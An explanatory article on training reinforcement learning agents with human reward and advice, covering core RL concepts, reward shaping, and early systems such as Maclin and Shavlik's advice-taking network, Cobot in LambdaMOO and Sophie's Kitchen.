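# Training Reinforcement Learning Agents with Live Human Feedback: From Advice-Taking to TAMER and COACH

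## What does it mean to train a machine with reward from a person?

In training by human reward, a person, the trainer, teaches a computer program or robot new behaviour by watching it act and signalling approval or disapproval, perhaps by pressing a button or saying "yes" or "no". The program adjusts what it does in response. The trainer writes no code and need not be able to do the task. Animal trainers work in much the same way. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites animals that guide the blind and locate mines in the ocean as proof that people can teach complex behaviour with simple signals.

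Training a machine with reward from a person is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns from numerical rewards rather than worked answers. The rewards usually come from a function written by a programmer, but here a person gives them. Researchers had two main reasons for this change. First, most people cannot write a reward function, but they can often tell good behaviour from bad. Second, an agent that starts from nothing may need hundreds or thousands of attempts, which Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* is unacceptable for a car learning to avoid road barriers. Their method, TAMER, and the COACH algorithm of MacGlashan and colleagues are two of the main attempts to make training by a person work.

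### A dog on a grid

MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square without stepping on green ones. In a simplified version of that task, the goal is two squares to the right of the start, and the square in between is green.

The *state* is the square the dog is on. An *action* is a step right, left, up or down. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that the dog uses to pick an action in each state. The *environmental reward* comes from the programmer's reward function, which in this example gives 10 for entering the goal, −10 for entering a green square and 0 for anything else. The trip ends at the goal.

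To compare whole trips, the agent needs one number per trip. That number is the *return*: the sum of the rewards, with later ones weighted less. The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Three routes are enough to show what γ does.

| First step | Route | Return at γ = 0 | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
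| Right | Through the green square, 2 steps | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| Up | Round the green square, 4 steps | 0 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Left | The long way round, 6 steps | 0 | 5.9 | 10 |

At γ = 0 the agent is *myopic* and counts only the immediate reward. It avoids the green square but has no reason to prefer up or left, since neither step gives an immediate reward. At γ = 1 the two routes tie again, because both end in a reward of 10 and delay doesn't reduce its value. The agent prefers the shorter of the two only when γ is between 0 and 1.

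Three more quantities describe how good a situation or a choice is. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its current policy. The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the expected return if it takes action a in s and follows the policy from then on. V is therefore the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

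A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose the dog already takes the best route from every square except the start, and γ is 0.9. The Q values at the start are then the ones in the table: −1 for right, 7.3 for up, and 5.9 for left. Early in training, the dog steps right 80% of the time, and up or left 10% of the time each. V(start) is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.1 × 7.3 + 0.1 × 5.9, or about 0.5, so stepping left has an advantage of 5.4. Later the dog always steps up, so V(start) is 7.3 and the advantage of stepping left is −1.4. The advantage became negative only because the dog's habits changed, since stepping left still has the same consequences.

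An agent does not start out with these numbers. One standard way of learning them is Q-learning, which Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, set out in a survey of the field. After each step from s to a new state s′ with reward r, the agent corrects its estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here α is a learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions available in s′. If all estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5, the dog's first trip along the four-step route changes only the last step's estimate, from 0 to 5. The second trip raises the estimate for the step before it to 2.25. Credit reaches the first step, which was the choice that mattered, only on the fourth trip. Working out which earlier action a reward was for is the problem of *credit assignment*, and it is a large part of why learning from scratch is slow. The agent also has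 to *explore*, for instance by taking a random action now and then, or it may never find the goal.

Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic is an estimate of V. After each step the agent computes the *temporal-difference error*, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which measures how much better things went than expected. A positive error makes the action more likely in future. For the early dog's step to the left, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 6.6 − 0.5, or 5.4, the same as the advantage.

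A person watching the dog can see where the green square is and approve of the step up as soon as it happens. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer removes most of the credit-assignment problem, because she weighs the long-term effects of an action herself and responds within moments. The agent then only has to match each signal to the right action within a short window.

### Four things a person can give a learner

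Reward is only one way to pass on what a person knows. Knox and Stone define **advice** as suggesting an action when a certain condition is true, for example "if the square ahead is green, go up". One such sentence can cover many situations. But the adviser has to know the right action, know when it applies and put both into a form the program can use. In 2009 that often meant a scripting or programming language. Language models have since made plain English far more usable, but they do not help when a person can see that the agent did badly and cannot say why, which Knox and Stone note sometimes happens.

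**Demonstration** asks the person to do the task. In *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, Chernova and Thomaz (2014) describe several ways to do this, such as steering the robot by joystick, moving its joints by hand, or performing the task with one's own body while the robot records. The last feels natural, but someone then has to work out how a human arm maps onto a robot's. Moving the joints by hand avoids that problem, but the teacher must be in the room with a robot that is safe to touch. In every case the teacher needs some skill. A learner that only copies can end up no better than its teacher, and some tasks, such as flying a simulated helicopter, are too hard for most people.

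**Evaluative feedback** is a judgement of how good the behaviour was, without instructions on what to do instead. Once a program turns it into a number, it is called *human reward*. The person only has to recognise good behaviour. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, observe that not everyone is an expert but "everyone's a critic", and they suggest that judging is arguably less mental work than steering. They argue this without measuring it, and the argument leaves out some drawbacks. The trainer has to be there while the agent practises, and she has to react quickly. The agent must also make its mistakes before she can object to them, and a press of "bad" after the dog steps right does not indicate whether up or left would have been better. Chernova and Thomaz list learning without the teacher's undivided attention as a benefit of critique,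 but Knox and Stone's case for easy credit assignment depends on the trainer paying attention.

In a **comparison**, the person looks at two stretches of behaviour and says which is better. She might watch recordings of the four-step and the six-step walk and pick the shorter. She does not have to react within a second or decide whether a walk deserves a 6 or a 7. But each answer covers a whole walk and does not identify the step that made the difference, so a program has to combine many answers to infer a reward function. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the later method behind many chatbots, relies mostly on comparisons.

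These categories overlap. Najar and Chetouani use "advice" for anything a teacher can communicate without performing the task, including evaluative feedback, and they treat comparisons as a form of evaluative feedback. They also distinguish *corrective* feedback, which follows a mistake, like criticism, but names the right action, like an instruction. The trainer must know the right action to give this feedback, but it gives the learner more information than a plain "bad".

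### Three readings of "good"

Suppose the dog steps left at the start and the trainer presses "good", which the program records as +1. How should the program interpret that number?

A person's feedback could be **a reward to be summed over time**, like the programmer's 10 for reaching the goal. The agent then looks for the behaviour that earns the largest total, and standard reinforcement learning applies unchanged. But if the trainer presses "good" after every step of any clean route, a six-step walk earns six presses and a four-step walk earns four, so the agent comes to prefer the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that anyone whose feedback is maximised must make sure it contains no unanticipated exploits.

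A person's reward could be **a label on a recent action**. On this reading, "good" means only that left was a good choice in that square. The agent doesn't need to add up rewards over time, because the trainer has already considered the action's long-term effects. Knox and Stone take this view, arguing that if the signal directly labels what the agent just did, picking the best-labelled action in each state is a complete policy. Najar and Chetouani trace the idea back at least to Dorigo and Colombetti, who set the discount factor to zero for the same reason in 1994. This view depends on trainers judging actions by their long-term effects, which Knox and colleagues conjectured but said they had not tested.

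Feedback could also be **a comment on a change in behaviour**, where "good" means "better than what you have been doing". A trainer who has watched the dog walk through the green square ten times may well praise a step to the left, then scold the same step a week later when the dog knows the short way. MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage. To compute it exactly, a trainer would need to see inside the learner; in practice, she estimates the learner's policy from its behaviour.

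Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, give each reading a formula. Summed reward is f = R(s,a), the task's own one-step reward. Their version of the label is 1 if the action matches the policy the trainer has in mind and 0 if it does not. The comment on change is f = A(s,a). For the dog at the start square, a perfectly consistent trainer would send the following:

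| What the trainer's number means | Right | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step reward | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Right-or-wrong label | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage, while the dog mostly steps right | −1.5 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Advantage, once the dog always steps up | −8.3 | 0 | −1.4 |

A label can also be graded, and the Q values (−1, 7.3 and 5.9) would be a natural choice of grades. For the step up, a 0 can mean "no reward yet" or "you do this already, so there is nothing to add", but in the row of labels it means "wrong". An agent built for one of these meanings can therefore learn the wrong lesson from a trainer who consistently uses another.

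Shah and colleagues point out that a designer does not know beforehand which scheme a trainer will use. Trainers may also mix schemes. Knox and Stone treat the signal as a label, but they suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, which is partway to treating the signal as a comment on change. Later methods differ in which of these readings they adopt.

### Two senses of "shaping"

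Much of this literature calls the process "shaping", a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse.

The older meaning of "shaping" comes from animal psychology. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces the first use of the word to an article by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, although descriptions of the procedure are older. In *How to Teach Animals*, Skinner explains how to get a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose. The trainer first pairs the click of a toy noisemaker with food until the click alone works as a reward. She then clicks for any movement. Once the dog is moving about, she clicks only when it turns towards the cupboard, then only when it moves nearer, and finally only when its nose approaches the handle. Skinner estimated that even a beginner would usually need no more than five minutes. He wrote that delaying the reward by one second destroys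 much of its effect.

Shaping, in Skinner's sense, means rewarding successively closer approximations to the target behaviour. In the first minute, the trainer clicks when the animal merely faces the cupboard, but a little later the same behaviour gets no click. This fits the view of feedback as a comment on change in behaviour much better than it fits a fixed reward function.

In reinforcement learning, "shaping" more often means adding a bonus to the task's own reward to speed up learning. The obvious bonuses can backfire. If the virtual dog gets 5 points for every step that brings it nearer to the goal and nothing for steps away, then at γ = 0.9 it earns a return of about 24 by pacing forever between the start and the square to its left, but only about 19 by walking round the green square to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced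 some well-known "bugs" of reward shaping to bonuses of the wrong form.

The right form of bonus is based on a *potential*, Φ(s), which can be any number the designer assigns to each state. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that a bonus equal to the new state's potential minus the old state's leaves the best policy unchanged. With discounting, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). When these bonuses are discounted and added up along a trip, the potentials of the states between the start and the goal cancel. If the potential at the goal is 0, the total is −Φ(start), whichever way the dog went. If Φ is minus the number of steps to the goal, ignoring the green square, all three routes gain exactly 2, so their ranking cannot change. The paper also proves a converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added bonus may make a worse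 policy come out best.

Knox and Stone use "shaping" in Skinner's sense, and they stress that their agent does not mix the trainer's signal with the environment's reward. Najar and Chetouani use the word more broadly, for any way of building a person's input into learning. "Reward shaping" on its own nearly always means a bonus added to the environment's reward.

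## How did the first learning agents take advice and reward from people?

In 1958 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a program called the Advice Taker in *Programs with Common Sense*, which was published the next year. A user would improve the program's behaviour by stating facts and goals in formal logic, and would need little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. In McCarthy's example, the user wants to get to the airport. The program is told that the user is at a desk at home, that the car is at home too, and that people can walk short distances and drive long ones. It should deduce that the user ought to walk to the car and drive to the airport. The Advice Taker was only a proposal, and it did not include learning from reward. If a user gave it bad advice, somebody would have to notice and correct it.

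An agent that also learns from reward can discover that advice was bad, and in the 1990s several researchers tried to combine advice with reward. In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Jeffery Clouse and Paul Utgoff let a teacher name an action for the learner to take at once. Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004), contrast this with advice that states a condition and applies from then on. For the dog on the grid, the first kind of advice is calling "up" at the start square, which requires a teacher who is watching at that moment, and the second is explaining the rule about green squares, which requires a learner that can use rules.

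### Compiling a rule into a neural network

Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik (1994), at the University of Wisconsin, built a learning agent that could use rules an observer occasionally suggested while watching it (*Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*). The observer wrote these suggestions in a simple programming language. The agent used Q-learning, with a neural network in place of a table of Q values. The network's inputs described what the agent sensed, and each output estimated the value of one action. Between them was a layer of hidden units, each of which combined several inputs into one number.

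*Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (Nandivada, 2000), a set of lecture slides about the 1994 paper, reproduces a sample rule from the video game the agent was learning. The rule is to move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. This takes the agent away from the enemy and around the obstacle.

The program first had to connect the rule's words to the agent's sensor readings. The agent divided its surroundings into sectors and measured what percentage of each sector every type of object filled. A compiler translated a list of terms specific to the game into calculations on these percentages, so "An enemy is near to the west" became a calculation on the sectors to the west.

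Next, the program added a hidden unit for the rule's condition. Maclin and Shavlik extended KBANN, a method for building a network from a set of rules, which Towell and Shavlik (1994) describe in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. The unit's weights are chosen so that it behaves like the word "and". Suppose that each of the two conditions feeds the unit with a weight of 4, and that the unit subtracts a threshold of 6. The result is 2 if both conditions hold and −2 if only one does. An S-shaped function then squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, giving an output of about 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

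The unit also needs a link to the output for moving east. Say the network had valued moving east at 0.5 and moving west at 1.0, and the new link has a weight of 1. When both conditions hold, the value of moving east rises to 1.38, so the agent now prefers it to moving west.

The second half of the rule, "then north", needs memory because the enemy and the obstacle may look different after one step. Maclin and Shavlik's network therefore has extra inputs that record what was active a step earlier and which action the agent just took. A second new unit becomes active if the rule applied on the last step and the agent moved east, and it raises the value of moving north. Loops work similarly. In another sample rule, a surrounded agent keeps pushing east and moving east until it can no longer push or is no longer surrounded.

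After this, Q-learning went on as before and could change the new units' weights like any others. If moving east turned out to be worth only 0.6 in that situation, the estimate of 1.38 would be 0.78 too high, and training would weaken the links responsible. If the advice was roughly right but its condition was too broad, training could adjust the condition instead. Maclin and Shavlik thus handled bad advice by letting the learner try it and gradually override it through experience.

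### What the advice was worth

The test game took place on a 7-by-7 grid, as Gustafson (2000), in *Paper Review #5*, a student's review of the 1994 paper, describes it. The agent collected rewards, avoided obstacles, and fled from enemies or killed them. Each game used a randomly generated layout and ended when an enemy caught the agent or after 500 steps. Agents trained for 1,000 games, received one of four sets of advice, and trained for another 2,000. The agents in the comparison group trained for 3,000 games without advice. Nandivada gives the averages:

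| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions taken before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Advice raised total reward by 30% to 52%. The effects also matched the content of the advice. Agents given advice on eliminating enemies captured nearly three times as many of them, and agents given advice on being surrounded survived longest. This makes it hard to attribute the gain to the extra units alone.

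Gustafson, however, called the improvements minor and objected that Maclin and Shavlik had not shown that advice reduces the amount of training an agent needs, since a larger network might need more. Whether the improvements are minor is partly a matter of taste, although an agent that lasts about 40 of a possible 500 steps has certainly not mastered the game. Both groups of agents trained for 3,000 games, so advice did increase reward for the same amount of training, but this doesn't show that an advised agent reaches a given level sooner.

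In another experiment, agents that received their advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 games all ended up at the same level of reward. An observer can therefore wait to see what the agent does badly before writing a rule about it. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) also reports that a later piece of advice can bring further gains, and that the method outperformed a naive way of using advice. But Maclin and Shavlik inserted the advice at points fixed beforehand, so they did not test whether an observer who watches an agent struggle can work out what to tell it.

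### Why ordinary people could not easily give advice

The sample rules are short, but their writer had to know that the agent perceives sectors and which words the compiler accepted. Somebody also had to define the term for "OK to push east" that the second rule depends on.

Later work in the same group still had this difficulty. *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning* (Torrey, Walker and colleagues, 2008) described training simulated soccer players to score against two defenders, one of them a goalkeeper. Someone who follows soccer might tell a striker to shoot when she is close and the goalkeeper is out of position. For the program, this advice had to be written as a distance below 10 from the striker to a particular part of the goal, and an angle above 40 between that part and the goalkeeper, measured from the striker. A person who gives good soccer advice may not know whether 40 is the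 right number.

The method did at least allow for wrong numbers. Torrey and colleagues treated advice as a soft constraint, under which the Q value of the recommended action should exceed the others by some margin. Their program chose its Q function by minimising

model size + C × misfit to the data + μ × misfit to the advice

where μ sets how much it costs to disobey the advice. The shooting rule sped up learning. Players without advice needed about 2,000 games to reach their final level, which was scoring in around half of them, and players with advice were ahead until about game 1,750. After that the difference disappeared, so in this task the advice saved time but did not lead to better play in the end.

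### English advice in simulated soccer

Kuhlmann and colleagues wanted people to give advice in plain English. They worked on keepaway, a small part of the RoboCup simulated soccer competition, in which three keepers try to keep the ball in a 20-metre square while two takers try to win it. The keepers earn a constant reward for each moment they have possession.

RoboCup already had a formal language in which a coaching program could instruct a team. In that language, "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10" is written as `((bowner our {2}) (do our {2} (pass {10})))`. The translator worked from the inside outwards. It first replaced the condition "player 2 has the ball" with its formal version. It then translated the action "pass to player 10" and combined it with "player 2 should" to form an instruction. Finally, it joined the condition and the instruction into a rule.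 A learning program learned these replacement patterns from sentences that people had annotated by hand.

To train and test the program, the researchers took 500 statements that teams had written in the formal language for a 2003 competition and put them into English. The program translated about a third of new sentences completely correctly and got most of the rest mostly right. The test was favourable because every sentence came from a valid formal statement, while a person giving advice during a match would say many things the language could not express.

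The other half of the project dealt with using the advice. Kuhlmann and colleagues kept the rules in an advice unit separate from the learner's own model. The unit checked which rules applied at that moment, then added 2 to an action's value if a rule was for it or subtracted 2 if a rule was against it. Suppose a keeper has learned values of 10 for holding the ball and 11 for passing. A rule in favour of holding raises 10 to 12, so the keeper holds. If holding is really worth only 10, further training lowers its learned value to 8. The rule still adds 2, so the total returns to 10 and the keeper goes back to passing.

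The researchers wrote four rules, which they described as first thoughts after watching the players:

- Hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres.
- Pass to a teammate in a different quarter of the field if no opponent is there.
- Pass to a teammate if the lane between you is clear.
- Do not pass along the edge of the field.

They ran five training trials with each rule and compared them with five trials without advice. The first two rules consistently led to longer possession, the third helped less, and the fourth showed no consistent benefit. Combinations of rules led to longer possession than no advice but did worse than the single rules, perhaps because two rules that recommend different actions cancel each other out.

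To the researchers' surprise, the holding rule improved the keepers' play without making them learn faster, the reverse of what Torrey and colleagues later saw with their shooting rule. One possible reason is that the advice unit could use information missing from the keeper's own model. The learner had 13 distances and angles, and none of them indicated whether a quarter of the field was empty, so some rules may have added information that practice could not supply. The holding rule is harder to explain this way, because the 13 included the distance to each opponent.

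Kuhlmann and colleagues tested translation and learning separately. The keepers received their rules directly in the formal language, not through the translator from English. The researchers also gave the keepers all-round vision instead of the simulator's usual 90 degrees, so that the advice unit always evaluated its conditions correctly. The study therefore did not show whether a soccer fan with no training in programming could improve a team by talking to it.

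### Clicker training for artificial dogs

Other researchers asked much less of the person. *Robotic Clicker Training* (Kaplan et al., 2002) adapted a method used by animal trainers to an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot pet, so that owners could teach it unusual behaviours and sequences of actions. Approval alone works poorly for this, because the robot may never perform an unusual trick for the owner to approve. Shaping, in Skinner's sense, gets round this problem by rewarding behaviours that come progressively closer to the trick.

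In *Integrated Learning for Interactive Synthetic Characters* (2002), Bruce Blumberg and colleagues presented an animated dog built with the same technique in mind. The dog could learn to respond to sounds such as spoken commands, and could combine its existing movements into new ones. This is harder than choosing among fixed actions in fixed states. A learner that hears "sit" for the first time does not know that the sound matters, what counts as the same sound next time, or which of its movements should follow. Blumberg and colleagues argued that these problems are easier to solve together than one by one, since a reward for an action is also evidence about the sound that came before it.

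Both papers mainly use demonstrations to argue that clicker training can work on an artificial animal. Neither was meant to measure how well newcomers would do at clicker training, or how it compares with steering the robot or writing rules for it.

### Cobot, an agent with 254 trainers

In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) let the public train Cobot, a program in the text-only online world LambdaMOO. LambdaMOO was set in a mansion, where users moved between rooms, talked, and typed actions such as hugging one another. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually had between five and twenty people in it.

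Cobot was popular before it learned from reward. It counted who talked to whom and answered questions about it. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) report in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that users began to compete for a higher place on its list of favourite playmates. When this service started, the share of events in the room that people directed at Cobot rose from 3 in 1,000 to over 50 in 1,000. The people who trained Cobot therefore already enjoyed having it around, and they belonged to a community that the researchers describe as curious and technically savvy.

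In May 2000 the researchers also made Cobot act on its own initiative. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, start a conversation about sports or politics in one of four ways, comment on the mood in the room, or introduce two users to each other. The other two actions each started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announced a theme, such as being tired of a news story, and everyone who felt the same joined in.

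Anyone could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. Hugging it counted as a weaker reward and spanking it as a weaker punishment. Cobot credited feedback to its most recent self-chosen action, and the learning algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions. Cobot thus treated human feedback as a reward to be summed over time. Some feedback went to the wrong action, because Cobot also answered questions and did not indicate which of its remarks were part of the experiment. A hug for a good answer might be credited to an unrelated comment about sports.

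To handle disagreements between users, Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and, at any moment, acted on a mixture of the policies of the people in the room. This kept the learning problem small, which mattered because feedback was scarce and users would lose interest if their training had no visible effect. It also stopped one keen trainer from deciding how Cobot behaved towards everyone else.

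Each of Cobot's policies was a set of weights, with one weight per action for every feature of the situation, such as how busy the room was. A positive weight made that action more likely when the feature was present. One feature was always on while the user was in the room, so its weights recorded which actions that user liked regardless of the situation.

Over five months, Cobot chose and took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, or about one event for every twenty actions. Users varied widely in how much feedback they gave, with 218 giving it 20 times or fewer and only 15 giving it 50 times or more. One person, "User M", supplied 594 events, almost a fifth of the total.

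For most users, Cobot learned almost nothing. Its policies for them stayed close to choosing among the nine actions at random, because these users had either given too little feedback or had no consistent preferences. For User M, who liked roll calls, the policy chose one with a probability of 0.99. User S, with 69 events, preferred comments on the mood of the room, and the policy chose those with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice. Cobot's actual behaviour shifted towards these preferences when User M or User S came in, and shifted back when they left. A few other users had preferences that depended on the situation. User O, for example, seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several.

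Cobot's average reward per action fell over the five months, which would usually be a sign of failure in reinforcement learning. But punishment also became rarer, and Users M and S gave less feedback even while Cobot was learning to do what they liked. Isbell and colleagues concluded that satisfied users stop bothering to respond, and that people also tire of a joke they once enjoyed. A designer can track progress by average reward when a programmed function keeps rewarding the same behavior in the same way. With people, a decline could mean that Cobot was doing well or that everyone had lost interest.

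The researchers therefore compared each user's policy with that user's own rewards, and found close agreement for M and S. This agreement confirms that the algorithm learned the pattern in its training data, but it is weaker evidence that these users were happier with Cobot at the end than at the beginning. The researchers had no second Cobot acting at random for comparison, and they considered it virtually impossible to replicate an experiment in a live community.

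Cobot's task also avoided the hardest part of reinforcement learning. A remark in a chat room succeeds or fails almost immediately, and none of Cobot's actions was a necessary step towards a distant goal. The experiment therefore could not show whether an agent could learn a task with many steps from a person's rewards, summed over time. Volunteers later tried to teach a task of this kind to a simulated cook in Sophie's Kitchen.

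## How do people use a reward signal when they teach?

Cobot's learning algorithm treated a reward from a person like a reward from a program, as a number that evaluates what the agent has already done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether people use rewards this way. At the MIT Media Lab, they built Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which a player trains a simulated robot. They recorded every reward that 18 people sent.

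### Baking a cake with rewards

In her doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) describes a robot named Sophie that has to learn to make a cake. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and the flour, eggs, spoon, bowl and baking tray start on the shelf. She can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object, and she can hold only one object at a time. The task has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. One successful sequence listed in the thesis takes 28 actions.

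Sophie learns by Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. The program provides only penalties, −0.04 for each step that doesn't finish the cake and −1 for a disaster such as putting the eggs in the oven, after which Sophie starts again. The player provides all other rewards, as numbers between −1 and 1, by dragging the mouse up for positive or down for negative. With this discount factor, a reward of 1 for the finished cake is worth only about 0.0004 at the first of the 28 steps. A player who wants Sophie to start well therefore has to reward the early steps as they happen.

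Players could also click on an object while sending a reward. The researchers told players that this showed Sophie what the message was about, but the learning algorithm did not use the clicks. They included the option only to find out what people were trying to communicate.

The 18 participants trained Sophie for as long as they felt necessary. The experimenter then tested her, and each participant earned between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake she could make alone. Seventeen of them succeeded. As a group, the participants had some experience with machine learning, rating it 3.7 out of 7 on average. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

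### Rewards for what Sophie should do next

The instructions described the rewards as feedback and said that players could not tell Sophie what to do, but many tried to anyway. A player commenting on what Sophie had just done should click on the object she last used, but for eight people, fewer than half of their object clicks were on that object. Many participants said in interviews that they had clicked on the object they wanted her to use next.

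To count how many people did this, Thomaz and colleagues looked for a case with only one sensible interpretation. If Sophie is facing the shelf and an empty bowl or tray is still on it, she can't have just completed a useful step in baking the cake, so praise for the bowl or tray must be a request to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such rewards, and for more than half of the participants, they made up a substantial share of all rewards for the bowl and tray.

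Ordinary Q-learning applies such a request to the wrong action. Suppose Sophie has just put the flour back on the shelf without using it, and the player clicks on the bowl with a reward of 1 to get her to pick it up. The algorithm credits her last action, so the value of putting the flour back rises from 0 to about 0.3. Sophie is no more likely to pick up the bowl, and she is more likely to put the flour back the next time she holds it in the same situation.

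The figure of 15 includes anyone who tried this even once, and the interface may have encouraged it, because clicking on an object is a natural way to point at it. If players had only had a "good" and a "bad" button, a request would have looked the same in the log as late feedback. The study therefore can't show how often people reward future actions on simpler interfaces.

Thomaz and Breazeal solved this by giving guidance its own channel. In their article *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, they argue that feedback should change the agent's estimates after an action, while guidance should influence its choice before one. In the new version of the game, rewards work as before, but Sophie waits briefly before she acts. If the player right-clicks on an object, a yellow square appears around it, and Sophie picks at random among the actions that involve that object.

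An expert first trained 20 agents, some with guidance and some without, following a strict procedure to find out how much guidance could help at best. Guidance reduced the number of actions Sophie needed by 39%. (MacQuarrie's 2012 summary of Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 paper *Teachable Robots* attributes this figure to ordinary participants, but it comes from the expert's agents.) Non-expert players also did significantly better with guidance. Their Sophie learned in fewer actions and attempts, failed less often and baked her first cake sooner.

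Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because a yellow square around the bowl is nearly an instruction and saves Sophie from trying things at random until she does something worth rewarding. The comparison shows that instructions and rewards together work better than rewards alone. That is useful for a designer, but it provides little evidence about how much an agent can learn from rewards.

### Showing the trainer what the learner is unsure about

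People can guide a learner better if they know when it needs help. Thomaz therefore had Sophie look at the objects she might act on before each action. If several actions had nearly equal Q values, she looked for a second at the object involved in each. If one action was clearly best, she looked at one object at most and then acted.

More than 75 people played this version of the game online, with or without the gaze. Thomaz defined low uncertainty as three or fewer equally good actions and high uncertainty as three or more, so guidance at exactly three counts as both. Players who saw the gaze gave 79% of their guidance at low uncertainty, compared with 85% for players who didn't, and 48% at high uncertainty, compared with 36%. Both differences were statistically significant, though modest.

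The gaze may not have been the only cause. Looking at four objects takes four seconds, so players in the gaze group had more time to send guidance when Sophie was uncertain. In the other group, her pause was the same length before every action. A version with the gaze group's pauses but no gaze would have shown whether players were responding to her eyes or just using the extra time.

Thomaz tried a similar idea on Leonardo, a humanoid robot with an expressive face. People used speech and pointing to teach it the names of three buttons, then asked it to switch them all on. In nine of the 18 sessions analysed, Leonardo followed people's pointing with its eyes and shrugged when confused. In the other nine, it stared ahead and communicated its state only when asked. The expressive sessions took 105 seconds on average and the others took 176, a difference that chance could still explain (p =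 0.08). The gap was much larger in sessions with at least two errors, at 112 seconds against 293, but this comparison uses only part of a small sample, and the robot's expressions may have affected which sessions had two errors. The difference was clearer in how often people checked what Leonardo knew by asking it to point to a button, which they did 1.4 times on average when it was expressive and 6.9 times when it was not.

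Once an agent shows what it is about to do, a trainer can also approve or disapprove before it acts. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* adds this option to Knox and Stone's TAMER method. Its interface has the usual two buttons for feedback on what the agent has done and two more for what it intends to do. The agent learns from both pairs in the same way. Like the yellow square, the extra buttons remove the need to infer whether a signal refers to a past or future action.

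### Why was most of the feedback positive?

On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards in the original study were positive. Most participants already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against the researchers' initial assumption that she had earned the praise by improving. The positive bias can lead an agent that plans ahead to put off finishing its task.

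Thomaz and colleagues suggested two explanations. The first is that people may treat Sophie as a social being who needs encouragement, and may feel bad about punishing her. The second is that punishment seemed not to work. When a player punishes Sophie for picking up the eggs, Q-learning lowers the value of that action, but she keeps holding the eggs. The player can see the change only when she is in the same state again, which may take a long time. Praise has no immediate effect either, but a robot that carries on after praise does not seem to be ignoring the player.

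Guidance could also have contributed to the bias towards positive rewards. A player who rewards the bowl to get Sophie to pick it up sends a positive number without praising anything she has done. If people sent many such requests early on, when Sophie knew least, most of their rewards could be positive even if they judged her actions evenly. The 69.8% figure does not separate guidance from feedback, so it is hard to tell how much of the bias comes from people's judgements.

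The interviews give the encouragement theory some support, since a number of participants said they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. But that isn't quite the same as wanting to be kind to her. Someone who thinks praise teaches better would use it even with a learner that had no feelings.

A later version of the game let players encourage Sophie separately, by aiming a reward at the robot herself to mean "you're doing well". The ordinary signal meant "that was a good thing to do". According to MacQuarrie, who gives no figures, the amounts of positive and negative reward then evened out. This favours encouragement as an explanation for the bias towards positive reward, since players who wanted to motivate Sophie now had another way to do it. It also counts against the idea that players were avoiding punishment mainly because she ignored it, since a button for encouragement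 does nothing to make punishment more effective. But without the size of the change, we can't tell whether encouragement explains most of the bias or only some of it.

Thomaz addressed the other explanation by making Sophie react to punishment immediately. If a player sent a reward below −0.25, Sophie undid her last action if she could. She put down what she had just picked up, picked up what she had just put down, or went back the way she had come. She could not undo the use of one object on another, such as adding eggs to the bowl. The punishment still lowered the action's Q value as usual.

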